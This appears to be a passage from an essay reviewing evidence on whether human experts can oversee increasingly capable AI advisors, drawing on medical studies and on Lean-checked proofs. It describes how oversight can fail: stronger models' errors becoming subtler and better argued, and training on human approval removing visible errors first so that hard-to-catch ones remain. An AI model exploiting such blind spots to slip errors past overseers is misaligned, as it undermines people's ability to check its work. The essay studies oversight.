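Telling people that a system is accurate may not make them rely on it more. Half of the general practitioners in the study by Pálfi and colleagues read that the risk calculator drew on data from 2.5 million patients and could distinguish cancer patients from others about 90% of the time. They moved only 0.4 percentage points further toward its estimates than the other doctors (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9).

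The doctors who read nothing about the calculator also gave it substantial weight, perhaps because they assumed it was good. Experience with an advisor seems to matter more than a description of it. Pálfi and colleagues report that in Yaniv and Kleinberger's work, judges who could learn from feedback gave a good advisor a weight of 0.52 and a poor one 0.26.

A more serious challenge comes from breast screening. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI system or another radiologist. Among equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI. The radiologists corrected the AI's errors more readily than those of other radiologists.

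However, this AI was only 74.0% accurate alone, while the radiologists who made first readings averaged 84.5%. The reviewers had also read a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes. If they were more suspicious of a weaker reader, their behaviour fits the premise. But in half of the cases they didn't know who had made the first reading, so they may simply have found the AI's mistakes easier to recognise.

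None of these studies gave the same professionals a weaker and a stronger AI system and compared how many errors they accepted from each. The premise is plausible, particularly for people who use a system daily and see it improve, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Which errors experts catch

The screening study also shows how an improving system could leave experts with errors that are harder to catch. The radiologists corrected some kinds of false alarm from the AI far more often than others.

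| What the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious | False alarms | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Benign macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits) | 46 | 29 (63%) |
| Benign microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) | 177 | 81 (46%) |
| Benign masses | 42 | 9 (21%) |

Together, the radiologists accepted 146 of these 265 false alarms, or 55%. If the developer eliminated the mistakes about calcium deposits, the same radiologists, with the same skill, would accept only 33 false alarms, but that would be 79% of those remaining.

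The developer could also fix the masses first, and then the catch rate would rise slightly. So the premise holds only if the errors people can easily see disappear sooner than the others. Training on human approval pushes in that direction. Difficult questions may also be difficult for both the person and the AI, as they were in the routing experiment by Xu and colleagues.

Where experts are at least as good as the system, oversight can work well. Across all 1,760 double readings, with human and AI first readers combined, the reviewers corrected 48% of the wrong first readings and overturned only 5% of the right ones. The ratio of these two rates, about 9, is far above the 3 needed to break even with first readers who were right about 75% of the time. Predictions based on experiments with novices would have been much too pessimistic for these radiologists.

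The results differ when the AI is better than the doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises this and two later trials, and finds that doctors working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

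A stronger system might also help its overseer find mistakes. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented content, in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually identified such errors when overseeing it, and the model corrected itself when they asked. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it doesn't include hallucinations they overlooked. An overseer must also suspect that something is wrong before they can ask the right question. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

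### More time, tools and colleagues

Real overseers may have more time than participants in an experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether at least a quarter of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, though time pressure made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with correct advice, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, extra time didn't help the people who researched GPT-4's answers. More time probably helps only overseers who know what to look for.

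The evidence is mixed on whether showing people an AI's reasoning helps them judge its advice. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when they saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning than when they had no AI. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from the model, and showing them its reasoning didn't reduce the effect. Doctors may know too little about rare blood diseases to find the faulty step.

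A second reviewer can help if she misses different errors from the first. Two reviewers who each catch half of a system's errors will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. Sharing an AI system could make their misses more alike. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI assistance (1 is perfect agreement), though some of that increase may come from the radiologists being right more often. An employer can protect the second reviewer's independence by asking for her opinion before she sees the AI's answer. Laboratory studies of single judges therefore probably underestimate what a well-organised team could catch.

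### Finding out who was right

In breast screening, it can take years to learn whether a radiologist's decision was right. Sossavi and colleagues confirmed cancers by examining tissue, but counted a woman as free of cancer only after two years of normal follow-up. Feedback would also be lopsided. At the ordinary screening rate of about six cancers per 1,000 screens, they estimate that starting with the AI would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000. A radiologist would learn of roughly 200 unnecessary recalls, but might not learn of the one missed cancer for years.

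Hospitals can reduce this problem by building an archive of mammograms with known outcomes. They can run each new version of the AI on the archive, mix its mistakes into the radiologists' work, and tell the radiologists afterwards what they missed. This could teach radiologists a lot, but those in the study got no feedback, so we can't tell from it how much.

The premise is therefore weaker for medical images than for questions whose answers never become known, such as what would have happened under a policy a government rejected. An archive also can't contain answers to questions that no expert has yet settled.

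### Answers that a computer can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, so an overseer can check them without matching the advisor's ability or trusting it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

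Nobody had to read the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to know that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

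Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran a full set of checks and found no errors. In his 265-page draft guide to the proof, the main inequality still depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide itself doesn't prove. So a computer could establish that the proof was right long before people could explain why.

None of the four premises matters much here, because a proof checker applies the same rules however persuasive the writing or capable the author. A 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared the same day. It had no computer check, so readers had to look for mistakes themselves. Torres reports that some readers using AI models described problems within hours.

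People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, some with Lean code. The post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), notes that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed that any paper with Lean code was fully verified would have made much the same mistake as a dermatologist who trusted an answer because of its citation.

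A task can be checked in this way only if its right answer can be defined exactly and tested mechanically. Some software meets both conditions. For example, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, a system for writing rules about who may access what, according to Lean's website. Even then, someone has to decide which security properties are worth proving.

The warfarin answer can't be fully checked by computer, because no formal statement captures everything that makes a prescription safe for a particular patient. A computer could check the dose arithmetic or look up known interactions, but a doctor would still have to weigh the patient's history. In most diagnoses, legal advice and policy recommendations, a computer can likewise check some parts but not the conclusion. The advice-taking experiments make oversight of fully checkable tasks look much harder than it is. For other tasks,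 automatic checks would remove some errors and leave people to find those that require judgement.

### Long documents and stronger advisors

In most of the experiments, participants gave a single number or choice, whereas overseers often review long reports or programs. If a report makes 200 claims, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, it has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who checks 20 of the claims at random has only a 10% chance of including any particular error. Experiments with short answers probably overestimate how many such errors she would catch. But contradictions in a long document can reveal a mistake, and she can correct one claim without rejecting the rest.

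Another limitation is that most of the language models in the oversight experiments, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The dermatologists' advisor, for example, ran on Llama-4 Scout. On questions about newly published cases, the same system answered 62.2% correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5, but the doctors in the experiment never saw the GPT-5 version's answers.

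Experiments with weaker models probably overstate the total number of errors an overseer will let through, because stronger models make fewer mistakes. They probably also overstate the share of errors she will catch, because a stronger model's errors are likely to be subtler and better argued. This second effect could reverse if the stronger model were much better at signalling when its answers are uncertain.

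Doctors using the GPT-5 version of the system would have to judge its answers better than the dermatologists did just to be as accurate as the system alone. The dermatologists ended up with the right answer on 34% of the questions the system got wrong, and with a wrong answer on 10% of those it got right. The GPT-5 version was right 93.0% of the time on a larger set of similar questions. If doctors using it had the same two rates, they would be right about 86% of the time, seven points less than if they accepted every answer.
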